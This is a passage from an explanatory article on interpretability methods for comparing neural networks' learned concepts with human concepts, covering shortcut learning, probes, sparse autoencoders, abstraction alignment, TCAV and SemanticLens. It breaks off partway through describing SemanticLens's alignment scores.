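# Comparing AI Models' Internal Representations with Human Concepts to Detect Misaligned Reasoning

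## How a model's concepts can be compared with human ones

Researchers compare a model's concepts with human ones to check how the model arrives at its answers. They write down the concepts a decision ought to rest on, identify the information the model computes on the way to that decision, and look for differences between the two. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and it borrows methods from cognitive science and neuroscience. It matters for safety because a model can give right answers for reasons its designers did not intend, and a test that only counts right answers will not detect this.

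A hypothetical fruit packer trains an image classifier to tell apples from lemons, using photographs in which every apple is red and every lemon is yellow. The engineers expect the classifier to use shape, but it uses colour and scores almost perfectly on new photographs from the same packing hall. After someone installs lamps with a reddish light, it starts labelling lemons as apples. Misaligned reasoning means reaching an output, right or wrong, through concepts or relations between concepts other than the intended ones. By that definition, the classifier's reasoning was already misaligned under the old lamps, when its answers were right.

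A shortcut is an unintended cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind well, but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape. They also describe a pneumonia detector that performed badly on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate. The star and moon training pictures fit a rule based on position as well as one based on shape, so a comparison with human concepts needs a written statement of which rule people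 intended.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. The fruit's colour would not count as a shortcut by that test, since shape alone gives the answer for every training photograph. It does count by the looser test that Geirhos and colleagues use, which requires good results on data like the training data and bad results on different data.

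### Layers, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input. A language model computes one at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). The model's representation is the way these lists encode information about the input. In image networks, the early layers respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on further examples, usually fewer and more specialised, which changes the weights and therefore the activations.

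A single number in the list, or neuron, often responds strongly to several unrelated things, so there may be no one number that stands for "red" or "round". Most methods therefore analyze combinations of numbers.

### Two views of what a concept is

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the field has no precise definition of a concept, and they connect this to an old division in philosophy. Platonists hold that a concept is an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances, while class nominalists hold that it is the set of cases it applies to, so roundness is the set of round things. Interpretability researchers mostly work with sets, because they judge what part of a network represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. Sets are also easy to compare by counting the cases that belong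 to one and not the other.

In the packer's training photographs, the red fruits and the round fruits are the same fruits. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) joins the two views by defining a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the descriptions are all those true of every object and the objects are all those that fit every description. Applied to the photographs, this definition gives a single concept with the descriptions "red" and "round". If someone adds a yellow apple, "round" becomes a concept of its own. Barez and colleagues count any distinct, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it.

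### Concept directions and probes

Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving along this direction makes the concept more or less present. Suppose one layer of the fruit classifier computes just two numbers, and four test photographs give the activations below. The classifier's last step adds the first number to three times the second, and outputs "apple" when the total exceeds 11.

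| Photograph | Activation | Roundness score | Classifier's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (6, 3) | 7 | 15 | apple |
| Yellow apple | (4, 1) | 3 | 7 | lemon |
| Lemon | (1, 2) | −7 | 7 | lemon |
| Lemon in red light | (3, 4) | −3 | 15 | apple |

The two round fruits have a mean activation of (5, 2) and the two lemons a mean of (2, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, −1), a concept direction for roundness. To score a photograph, one multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in this direction and adds the results (the dot product). The red apple scores 3×6 − 1×3 = 15. Subtracting 8, the value halfway between the two means' scores, gives round fruits positive scores and lemons negative ones, as in the third column.

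A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. In the version that Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, describe, it computes z·v + b, where z is the activation, v the concept direction and b a constant. Training looks for values of v and b that put activations with the concept above zero and the rest below. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the score t into a probability (a score of 3 becomes about 0.95), and training minimises

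average of −log σ(z·v + b) over examples with the concept, plus average of −log(1 − σ(z·v + b)) over examples without it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that this procedure, logistic regression, can find a direction that separates the groups better than the subtraction above because it uses every training example instead of only the two means.

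A probe may still detect something other than the concept it is meant to detect. If the only photographs were the red apple and the ordinary lemon, subtraction would give (5, 1), a mix of roundness and redness. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains that a probe for grammatical category can succeed by detecting which word is present, because most words usually belong to one category. High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got 74% accuracy from probes whose training data contained no pictures of the target concept, compared with 81% from ordinary probes.

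### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples, so they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are based on the idea of superposition, which is that a network may hold many more concepts than it has neurons. This could be possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

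In the basic version that Zhang and colleagues set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths a, and a decoder builds a copy x̂ from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W terms are grids of weights and the b terms are constants, all of them set by training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature. If feature 7 has strength 2 and feature 31 has strength 0.5, the copy is twice column 7 plus half of column 31, plus b_dec. Training minimises

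‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths, or 2.5λ here. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate.

The dictionary's features start out unlabelled, and people or another model usually label each one from the inputs that activate it most. Zhang and colleagues stress that a feature's meaning comes from these examples, because a direction alone does not specify an interpretable concept. Features seldom match human concepts one to one. A concept may be split across several features or absorbed into a narrower one. Researchers also use the word "feature" for other things, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits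 among them.

### Encoded and used

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Adding the roundness direction (3, −1) to the ordinary lemon's activation (1, 2) gives (4, 1), the activation of the yellow apple. This raises the roundness score from −7 to 3, but the classifier's total stays at 7 and the output stays "lemon". Adding (2, 2) instead, which is the mean activation of the two red-looking photographs minus that of the two yellow ones, gives (3, 4). This raises the total to 15 and changes the output to "apple". The network encodes roundness, in that a probe can read it from the activations, but its output depends on redness.

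Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on real models. Given the text "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for "part of France" from the activation at "Paris", added one for "part of Germany", and checked whether Germany had become the likelier continuation. At each layer they changed the activation h to

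h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

where β sets the strength and ‖h‖, the length of the activation, keeps the change in proportion. On the model Llama 3.1 8B such edits succeeded 56% of the time across five subject areas. Random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time, so the effect came from the direction and not from the size of the push. Another model, Qwen3 14B, gave a different picture. For living things its activations revealed the right parent category in 80% of cases, while steering worked in 12%.

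A toy task in which researchers know every relevant variable can separate more cleanly what probes can read from what a model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets. Their probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The models relied on an attention link, a route for passing information between positions, from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

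A model can also fail to use information it has when it needs it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials the model answered wrongly.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deleting the depth and distance directions had done little harm, but Sharma and colleagues used a different intervention and found that these directions helped compute the attention links. A network may also hold the same concept in several places or forms, and a test of one direction gives no evidence about the others.

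### The parts of a comparison

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023; cited in some later papers under Sucholutsky's name) proposed a common description for studies that compare the internal representations of two systems, whether people, animals or machines. Such a study has data, two systems, measurements of each, embeddings that put the measurements into comparable form, and an alignment function δ(v, w) that turns the embeddings v and w into a score. Comparing a model with humans therefore involves four choices: the inputs that both sides share, a reading of the model, a human reference, and a function that compares them. The reading may be a probe's score, a set of features or the model's output probabilities. The human reference is a written record of the human side, such as a taxonomy, a diagnostic checklist, a set of similarity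 judgements or a rule.

Representational similarity analysis, a widespread method, computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each system and correlates the two sets of distances. The classifier would score fairly well on the four fruit photographs, even though it mislabels half of them. The two apples are 2.8 apart, as are the two lemons, while each apple is at least 3.2 from each lemon. A person sorting by kind of fruit would group them the same way. The score would not reveal the errors because distances between activations do not show which differences the classifier's last step uses. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the general point that a similarity score will not fully capture how alike two computations are unless researchers know how much each part of a representation matters to the system's computation.

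The choice of comparison function can reverse the result. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the proportions swapped. Regression, which tests whether one system's activations predict the other's, rates the two as identical, while similarity analysis rates them as very different. The choice of inputs matters just as much. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture can look well matched until they are tested on pictures where the two cues conflict. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend mixing natural inputs with controlled ones that separate such cues.

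### Three kinds of mismatch

A comparison may show that an intended concept is absent, usually because a probe for it does no better than chance. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a probe may fail this way because the network never formed the concept or because it encodes the concept in a way that a linear direction cannot capture. A failed linear probe does not show which explanation is correct.

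The comparison may instead show that the model uses an unintended concept, such as the fruit's colour or the hospital's metal token. A probe is not enough to show this, because the network may encode the token without using it. Researchers have to change the concept and check whether the output changes. They also have to suspect the concept before they can test for it, which is hard when it has no human name.

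A model may also have the right concepts but relate them wrongly. In Llama 3.1 8B's activations, Sakata and colleagues found dolphins correctly placed under cetaceans, but the next level up was fish instead of mammals. They had included only relations that the model identified correctly in multiple-choice questions, so the error may come from their linear method of reading the activations rather than from the model. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) found a broader mismatch in an image classifier. Most of its mistakes confused things from different categories in the human hierarchy, because it grouped things by visual similarities such as colour, while people group them by biology and use.

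## Testing predictions against a human concept hierarchy

Abstraction alignment is a method for checking whether a model relates concepts as people do. Boggust and colleagues presented it in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and used it on the image classifier that grouped things by colour and other visual similarities. The method compares a model's probabilities for its possible answers with a written hierarchy of human concepts, so it doesn't need access to the model's activations.

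In the first version of the study, released in 2024, Boggust and colleagues show why these relations matter by imagining a model whose training pictures show only cooked crabs. It might learn that crabs are a kind of food and then fail to recognise one on a beach. Most interpretability methods measure a model's sensitivity to one concept at a time, so the analyst must work out whether the links between concepts are right.

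### Adding up probabilities

This method uses an abstraction graph as its human reference. The graph's edges run from specific human concepts to more general ones. For example, "schnauzer" leads to "dog", which leads to "animal". The edges never form a loop, so every path upwards ends at a most general concept, the root. Existing graphs of this kind include WordNet for English words and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for diagnoses.

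For each input, the algorithm first matches each of the model's possible answers to a concept in the graph. It gives each of these concepts the probability the model assigned to that answer, and gives all other concepts zero. Then it works upwards from the most specific level, adding each concept's value to its parent's. If a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.5 for orchid, 0.3 for tulip and 0.2 for bee, "flower" ends up with 0.8 and "insect" with 0.2. Boggust and colleagues call the result a fitted abstraction graph.

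Some graphs allow a concept to have two parents. If both parents lead to the same ancestor, the published pseudocode would add the concept's probability to that ancestor twice. This error does not occur in the image study, because each class in its hierarchy has only one parent.

The method assumes that a model's uncertainty shows which concepts it treats as similar. Over many pictures, a model that has learned the human groupings should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles.

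### Three measures

Abstraction match measures how much of a model's uncertainty disappears one level up. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where the v are the values of all the concepts at one level. Entropy is zero when one concept has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For a specific level h and a more general level g,

M(g, h) = average over inputs of [H(values at level h) − H(values at level g)]

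Boggust and colleagues show three photographs for which a classifier assigns roughly 60% probability to one class and 20% to each of two others. The entropy in each case is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.95 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The photographs differ one level up in the concept hierarchy. The second row of the table assumes that the 60% is on the shark.

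| Classes with 60%, 20% and 20% | Groups one level up | Entropy one level up | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | Trees 100% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Three classes from unrelated groups | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 | 0 |

In the first case, the classifier has identified a tree and is unsure only of the species. In the last case, it assigns probability to things as different as elephants and mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey. A list of the three probabilities alone would not distinguish these two cases.

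The formula does not use the correct answer. A model that gave a photograph of an apple a 99% probability of being a motorcycle would have almost no entropy at either level, so the mistake would barely affect the score. The 2024 version had a further measure that does use correct answers, which Boggust and colleagues called accuracy alignment:

(right answers at the general level − right answers at the specific level) / wrong answers at the specific level

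For 76% of the tree pictures that the classifier got wrong, "tree" was still the group with the highest total. If wrong answers fell evenly on the other 99 classes, only about 4% would be other trees.

Subgraph preference compares two parts of the graph, a and b:

P(a, b) = share of inputs for which the highest value in a exceeds the highest value in b

One part might contain all the words more specific than "journalist", for example, and the other all the words more general than it.

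Concept co-confusion looks for pairs of concepts, k and l, that a model often mixes up:

C(k, l) = sum over inputs of H(v_k, v_l) / sum over inputs of H(0.5, 0.5)

For a single input, values of 0.4 and 0.6 give a score of 0.97, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. A concept and its own ancestor will often score highly, so the informative pairs are those from separate branches. The printed formula does not rescale the two values to add up to one, so values of 0.3 and 0 would score 0.52, more than 0.9 and 0.1, even though the model gave the second concept no probability. Two concepts that are each fairly likely on different inputs could therefore look like a confused pair. A high score is a reason to inspect the individual inputs, which users can do in the method's interactive tool.

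### An image classifier's mistakes

A self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still treat it correctly, but mistaking a truck for the sky has contributed to real accidents. Boggust and colleagues used their method to separate minor mistakes from serious ones in ResNet20, a small image network. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. The dataset's creators sorted the classes into 20 groups of five, and adding a root gives a three-level hierarchy of 121 concepts.

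The network classified 67.7% of the test photographs correctly. In nearly half of its decisions, it concentrated the probability on a single class or group, and these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of its decisions, it spread the probability over at least four separate concepts, and these accounted for half of its mistakes. These figures imply an error rate of about 12% for the first set of decisions and about two-thirds for the second.

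Boggust and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes were not harmless mix-ups between similar classes. That seems right, but the 18% is only a rough measure of the harmless ones. The search behind it uses the spread of probability and ignores the correct answer, so the 18% would include confident mistakes about the wrong kind of thing. Classifiers also tend to make more mistakes when they are uncertain, whichever classes they are uncertain between. The study does not compare its results with entropy alone, so it is unclear how much the hierarchy helps predict mistakes.

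The hierarchy is more useful for showing which groupings the network has learned. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people". Someone who needs to detect people, regardless of age or sex, could tolerate these errors. Much of the uncertainty about trees also disappeared one level up, but uncertainty about medium-sized mammals, invertebrates other than insects, and a group called "vehicles 2" mostly remained.

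### Language models and professions

The method can also show whether a language model answers at a useful level of detail. If someone asks for Claude Monet's profession, "painter" is a better answer than "worker". If the model is uncertain, "artist" is a better answer than a guess of "photographer". Boggust and colleagues tested five early language models (two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2) on S-TEST, a benchmark of sentences with a blank for a person's occupation, a person's birthplace or the location of a place. Each sentence has one specific answer and one general one, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of a ski resort.

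Boggust and colleagues replaced this pair of answers with part of WordNet. For occupations, the graph had more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels. They used subgraph preference to make three comparisons. They did not add each concept's probability to the concepts above it, because general words such as "artist" are themselves possible answers. The table gives the results for occupations.

| Model | Specific answer among the 10 likeliest words | Benchmark's specific answer beats its general one | Any specific answer beats any general one | Any correct answer beats all other occupations |
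|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 28% | 70% | 79% | 0.7% |
| BERT large | 22% | 72% | 82% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa base | 25% | 62% | 79% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 22% | 71% | 82% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 | 16% | 57% | 52% | 17% |

The wider comparison often changes the result. For locations, BERT large gave the benchmark's specific answer a higher probability than its general one in only 42% of sentences, but in 97% at least one specific answer was more probable than every general one. Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly favor specific answers and that the older test was too strict. GPT-2 is an exception, since a specific answer was the most probable in 52% of sentences for occupations and 45% for locations.

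These percentages also depend on which words are in each set. WordNet's most general concepts include "physical entity" and "object", and a model may give these low probabilities because people hardly ever use them in a sentence about someone's job. The last column compares a few correct words with a much larger number of other occupations, so one of the others will often rank highest even when the model is nearly right. The column is better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them is wrong. In that column, GPT-2 did best on occupations, although it had the lowest accuracy.

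Three specialists in evaluating language models also explored the occupation results with the interactive tool. One sentence was about someone called Push Button, whose listed profession is composer. The usual benchmark would count the answer "photographer" as wrong. Adding up the probabilities showed that they all fell under "artist", so the model was right about the general category. One of the specialists suggested improving answers by having the model reply with the most specific concept whose total probability passes some threshold, but the study did not test this.

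Another specialist searched for pairs of occupations with high co-confusion and no shared ancestor. The search found "journalist" and "photographer", which made sense because the same person may do both jobs, but also "lawyer" and "painter", which did not make sense. The specialists suspected that the lawyer-painter pairing came from the model's training text, and one wanted to check whether the two words occurred together there. The study does not report such a check. Because of the weakness in the co-confusion formula, the pairing may not mean that the model mixes up the two professions within the same sentence.

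The specialists' tool also showed some probability on "professional" in all 4,994 sentences. One specialist suggested that this was because the training text often describes people as "a professional" without naming an occupation. Another possible explanation is that WordNet classifies lawyers and many other occupations under "professional", so their probabilities add to its total.

### Auditing hospital codes

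A model can also learn a mismatch from its training labels. MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital records in which each patient's notes are labeled with codes from the ninth edition of the ICD. Researchers use it to train models to assign these codes automatically. Hospitals use the codes to justify costs to insurers. Human coders may apply them wrongly because they are inexperienced, because the system is complicated, or because they want to increase a payment. A model that reproduced these incorrect codes would still score well on the dataset.

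Boggust and colleagues applied their method to labels assigned by human coders, without a model. The ICD hierarchy supplied 21,116 concepts on seven levels. For each of 3,372 notes, a concept's value was the number of assigned codes at or below it. Co-confusion showed which codes tended to appear on the same notes. Two professional coders and two managers from national health organisations examined the results.

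The experts expected much of what they found, such as high blood pressure appearing alongside hormonal and metabolic diseases like diabetes. They also found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth. The records come from a large hospital, and the managers worried that a model trained on them would do badly in a specialist maternity clinic. The coders objected to the many "other" and "unspecified" codes. A good coder asks the doctor for more information before using one of these, and insurers are more likely to pay when the code is specific. A model trained on the records might overuse the vague codes or fail to learn the distinctions between the diseases they cover.

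The 2024 version of the study analysed MIMIC-III without experts, and it illustrates how easily an outsider can misread a hierarchy. Boggust and colleagues noticed that notes often combined disease codes with supplementary codes, which the ICD provides for circumstances other than a disease or injury, and interpreted this as a misalignment. In the 2025 study, a professional coder looked at how codes were distributed on individual notes and considered it normal, because one visit might produce twenty diagnosis codes, two procedure codes and perhaps a supplementary one.

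Both versions note that the ICD's tenth edition made codes more specific, which fits the complaint about vague codes. This supports the idea that a mismatch can reveal a fault in the human reference. But the change came before the study, so the method recovered a known problem rather than predicting a new one.

The evidence from experts is limited. Seven people took part across the language and hospital studies, in six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. These specialists could use the tool and came up with new questions while doing so. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with other methods, so the interviews do not show whether it works better.

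### Whether confusion shows similarity

All the results for models assume that a model confuses the concepts it treats as similar. Part of this assumption is easy to test, because we can check whether confusions follow a human hierarchy at all. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, trained five image networks on CIFAR-100 and compared how often they confused each pair of classes with how close the two classes are in WordNet. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.39. A baseline that encoded only that each class is identical to itself and different from the rest reached 0.21, as did a measure of low-level visual similarity based on such things as differences between pixels. Human categories therefore predict confusions better than low-level visual similarity does, but they don't account for most of the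 pattern.

One such cause is that a photograph may show more than one thing. In Brust and Denzler's comparison of WordNet with visual similarity, the three strongest disagreements all paired "forest" with an animal that people usually photograph against a similar background. A network that divides its probability between "deer" and "forest" may be responding to a picture that contains both. Boggust and colleagues accept that individual pictures can mislead in this way, so they rely on averages over many pictures. Averaging reduces the effect of occasional misleading pictures, but it does not help when most photographs of an animal have trees in the background.

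Boggust and colleagues also argue that the source of a model's uncertainty does not matter. A model may be uncertain because it has seen too few examples or because the input is ambiguous even to people, and in their view both kinds reflect the boundaries between its concepts. Treating both kinds alike works for predicting future mistakes on similar inputs, but less well for learning about the model's concepts. A network that separates sharks from dolphins in sharp photographs could still mistake a blurred shark for a dolphin.

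A more direct test compares a network's confusions with similarities measured inside it. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) used the weights of the last layer, where each class has its own list of numbers. Two classes with similar lists respond to similar information from the layers below. For each of eight networks trained on photographs in 100 classes, they drew one graph linking the classes with the most similar weights and another linking the classes the network confused most, then counted the links shared by both. The overlap was greater in networks whose internally similar classes were also related at a more specific level in WordNet. Confusion therefore reflects internal similarities better in some networks than in others. It seems to be least reliable where a network's groupings are furthest from human ones, which are the cases that abstraction alignment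 aims to find.

Filus and colleagues also looked at pairs of classes that a network represented as similar but WordNet places far apart. One network's weights put coral reefs close to a reef fish, although the two share no WordNet category more specific than "object". This is probably because they appear in the same photographs. Another network put toucans close to green mambas, possibly because both have green markings and similar surroundings. These explanations are guesses based on a few pictures per pair.

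The method's most serious limitation for detecting misaligned reasoning is that it needs uncertainty in the model's predictions. Under the original lamps, the fruit packer's classifier might give the correct label a probability close to 100% for almost every apple and lemon, leaving hardly any confusion to analyze even though it was using colour instead of shape. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that they can learn little from their method when a model is confidently correct, and they suggest looking for the hierarchy in the model's activations instead.

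### When the hierarchy is at fault

A low score may also mean that the human hierarchy is a poor standard. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, so a network that confuses sharks with whales appears misaligned. But the features that matter to a zoologist, such as gills and blowholes, are hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide. A person who had only these pictures might well group large sea animals together too.

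The "vehicles 2" group has a simpler fault. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two groups, with no clear principle. Buses and trains are in one group and streetcars are in the other. A network that confuses a bus with a streetcar makes an understandable mistake, but abstraction match scores it like a confusion between two unrelated things.

WordNet also has gaps. It contains Patagonia but omits many towns there, so if a model answers with the name of a missing town, the calculation leaves that answer out. Strict categories may also be the wrong way to represent some human knowledge. Psychologists have found that people see things as belonging to a category to different degrees. For example, people consider a schnauzer a better example of a dog than a wolf is, even if a biological definition covers both. Doctors also group diseases differently depending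 on their training and experience, and a single official hierarchy represents only one of these groupings.

Boggust and colleagues suggest that the response should depend on the task. If it requires biological categories, developers should find training data that shows biological differences. If visual categories are enough, they can rewrite the hierarchy to group animals by appearance. But a model will score well against a hierarchy rewritten to match its confusions. To keep the comparison meaningful, developers would need to justify the new groups by what the task requires, and preferably test them on a model they did not use to revise the hierarchy.

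### Tests on newer models

The language models in the study date from around 2019 and are far weaker than current ones, so we can't infer much from their scores about the models people use now. The full method is also harder to apply to many current models. It needs a probability for every word in the graph, which companies that sell access to a model often do not provide, and modern chatbots usually reply in sentences instead of filling a blank with one word.

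Later studies have instead tested newer models by asking a separate question at each level of a hierarchy. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) put about a million multiple-choice questions to models that accept both images and text. A model might have to choose the species of a plant in an image from four options, then its genus, then its family. The wrong options were those that another model rated most similar to the image. The main score was the share of images for which a model answered correctly at every level.

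GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right species for 63% of plant photographs but was right at every level of the hierarchy for only 36%. For manufactured objects, the figures were 86% and 28%. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer open model, scored 84% and 25% on the same objects. GPT-4o was much more consistent on birds, with 87% and 82%. Changing the instructions, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, made little difference in the models Tan and colleagues tested this way.

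The hierarchy may again partly explain the low scores for manufactured objects. The categories come from WordNet, which classifies a garbage truck as a wheeled vehicle and a wheeled vehicle as a container. Tan and colleagues cleaned up the categories before testing, but a model could still fail on a category that most people would find strange. This explanation is less convincing for plants, because their levels follow standard biology.

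Tan and colleagues' test can detect when a model, asked directly, names a fish correctly but denies that it is a vertebrate. Abstraction alignment cannot detect this error, and a model that makes it could still get a perfect abstraction match. When Boggust and colleagues add the probability of "tulip" to "flower", they take the link between the two from the human graph, so the model never has to show that it knows a tulip is a flower.

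The results also show that a model's outputs can misrepresent what it encodes. Tan and colleagues trained linear probes at several stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the information needed to classify the images at each level of the hierarchy was still present in the last layer. In the open models, they traced the problem to the language component, which often failed similar questions in text alone even though its activations contained cues to the hierarchy.

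*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) tried to correct this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list every level of the hierarchy before answering. Scores on plants rose substantially, but the improvement carried over poorly to other material. The model could also list different orders and species for the same photograph when asked about different levels.

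## Checking a skin-lesion classifier against dermatologists' criteria

Abstraction alignment reveals little about a classifier that is confidently correct, so other methods compare human concepts with the network's activations. Researchers have often tried these methods on classifiers for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because dermatologists have written down the signs they look for. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified classifier that gave higher melanoma scores to photographs with surgical skin markings. The markings lowered its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

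### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets' activations at one layer. The probe gives a direction for the concept, called the concept activation vector.

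The next step measures whether the network's output depends on that direction. For an input x and a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation, v is the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the class score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves in the direction of v.

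The fruit packer's classifier computes its apple score by adding the first number in its activation to three times the second, so its gradient is (1, 3) for every photograph. The dot product of the gradient with the redness direction (2, 2) is 1×2 + 3×2 = 8, or about 2.8 after scaling, so more redness raises the apple score. The dot product with the roundness direction (3, −1) is zero, so the classifier encodes roundness without using it.

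The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = inputs in the class with S(x) > 0 / all inputs in the class

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that moving the model's internal representation of a picture slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures. It doesn't measure how large the increases are.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one image network, this test removed the concept "dotted" at a layer where the concept had scored highly for zebras.

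Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see how much each one relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. They also gave 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. People using the maps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

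For their medical example, Kim and colleagues used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored highly, which fits the network's tendency to grade mild cases as grade 2. A doctor who saw the scores said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1. The comparison showed her a specific medical disagreement with the network that its error rate alone would not have revealed. It did not prove that the aneurysms caused the wrong grades, because Kim and colleagues did not remove them from the images and check whether the grade changed.

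TCAV is still in use. *MelanomaNet* (2025), for example, includes a fast version of it in a system for explaining melanoma predictions. But like other probe-based methods, TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought to name.

### How SemanticLens labels neurons

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from the network's neurons instead of a list of concepts. SemanticLens is designed to sort every neuron in a layer by whether it matches a listed valid concept, a listed spurious one, or neither. An earlier method, Network Dissection (2017), also labelled individual neurons, but it needed many images in which people had marked the concepts. SemanticLens instead gets its labels from an image-text model such as CLIP.

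CLIP converts each image or piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It was trained on pairs of images and captions to place the embeddings of matching pairs close together in a shared space and those of other pairs further apart. A picture of a palm tree should therefore have an embedding close to that of the words "palm tree".

For each neuron k, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the parts that matter to the neuron. It then averages their embeddings:

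θ_k = (1/m) × sum of F(x) over the m cropped images

F(x) is the image-text model's embedding of image x. Averaging these embeddings reduces the influence of backgrounds that appear in only a few images. Dreyer and colleagues used 30 images per neuron for everyday photographs and 20 for skin lesions, for which they had a smaller test set.

The method compares this average with the embedding of each written concept, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

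s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Each neuron receives two alignment scores:

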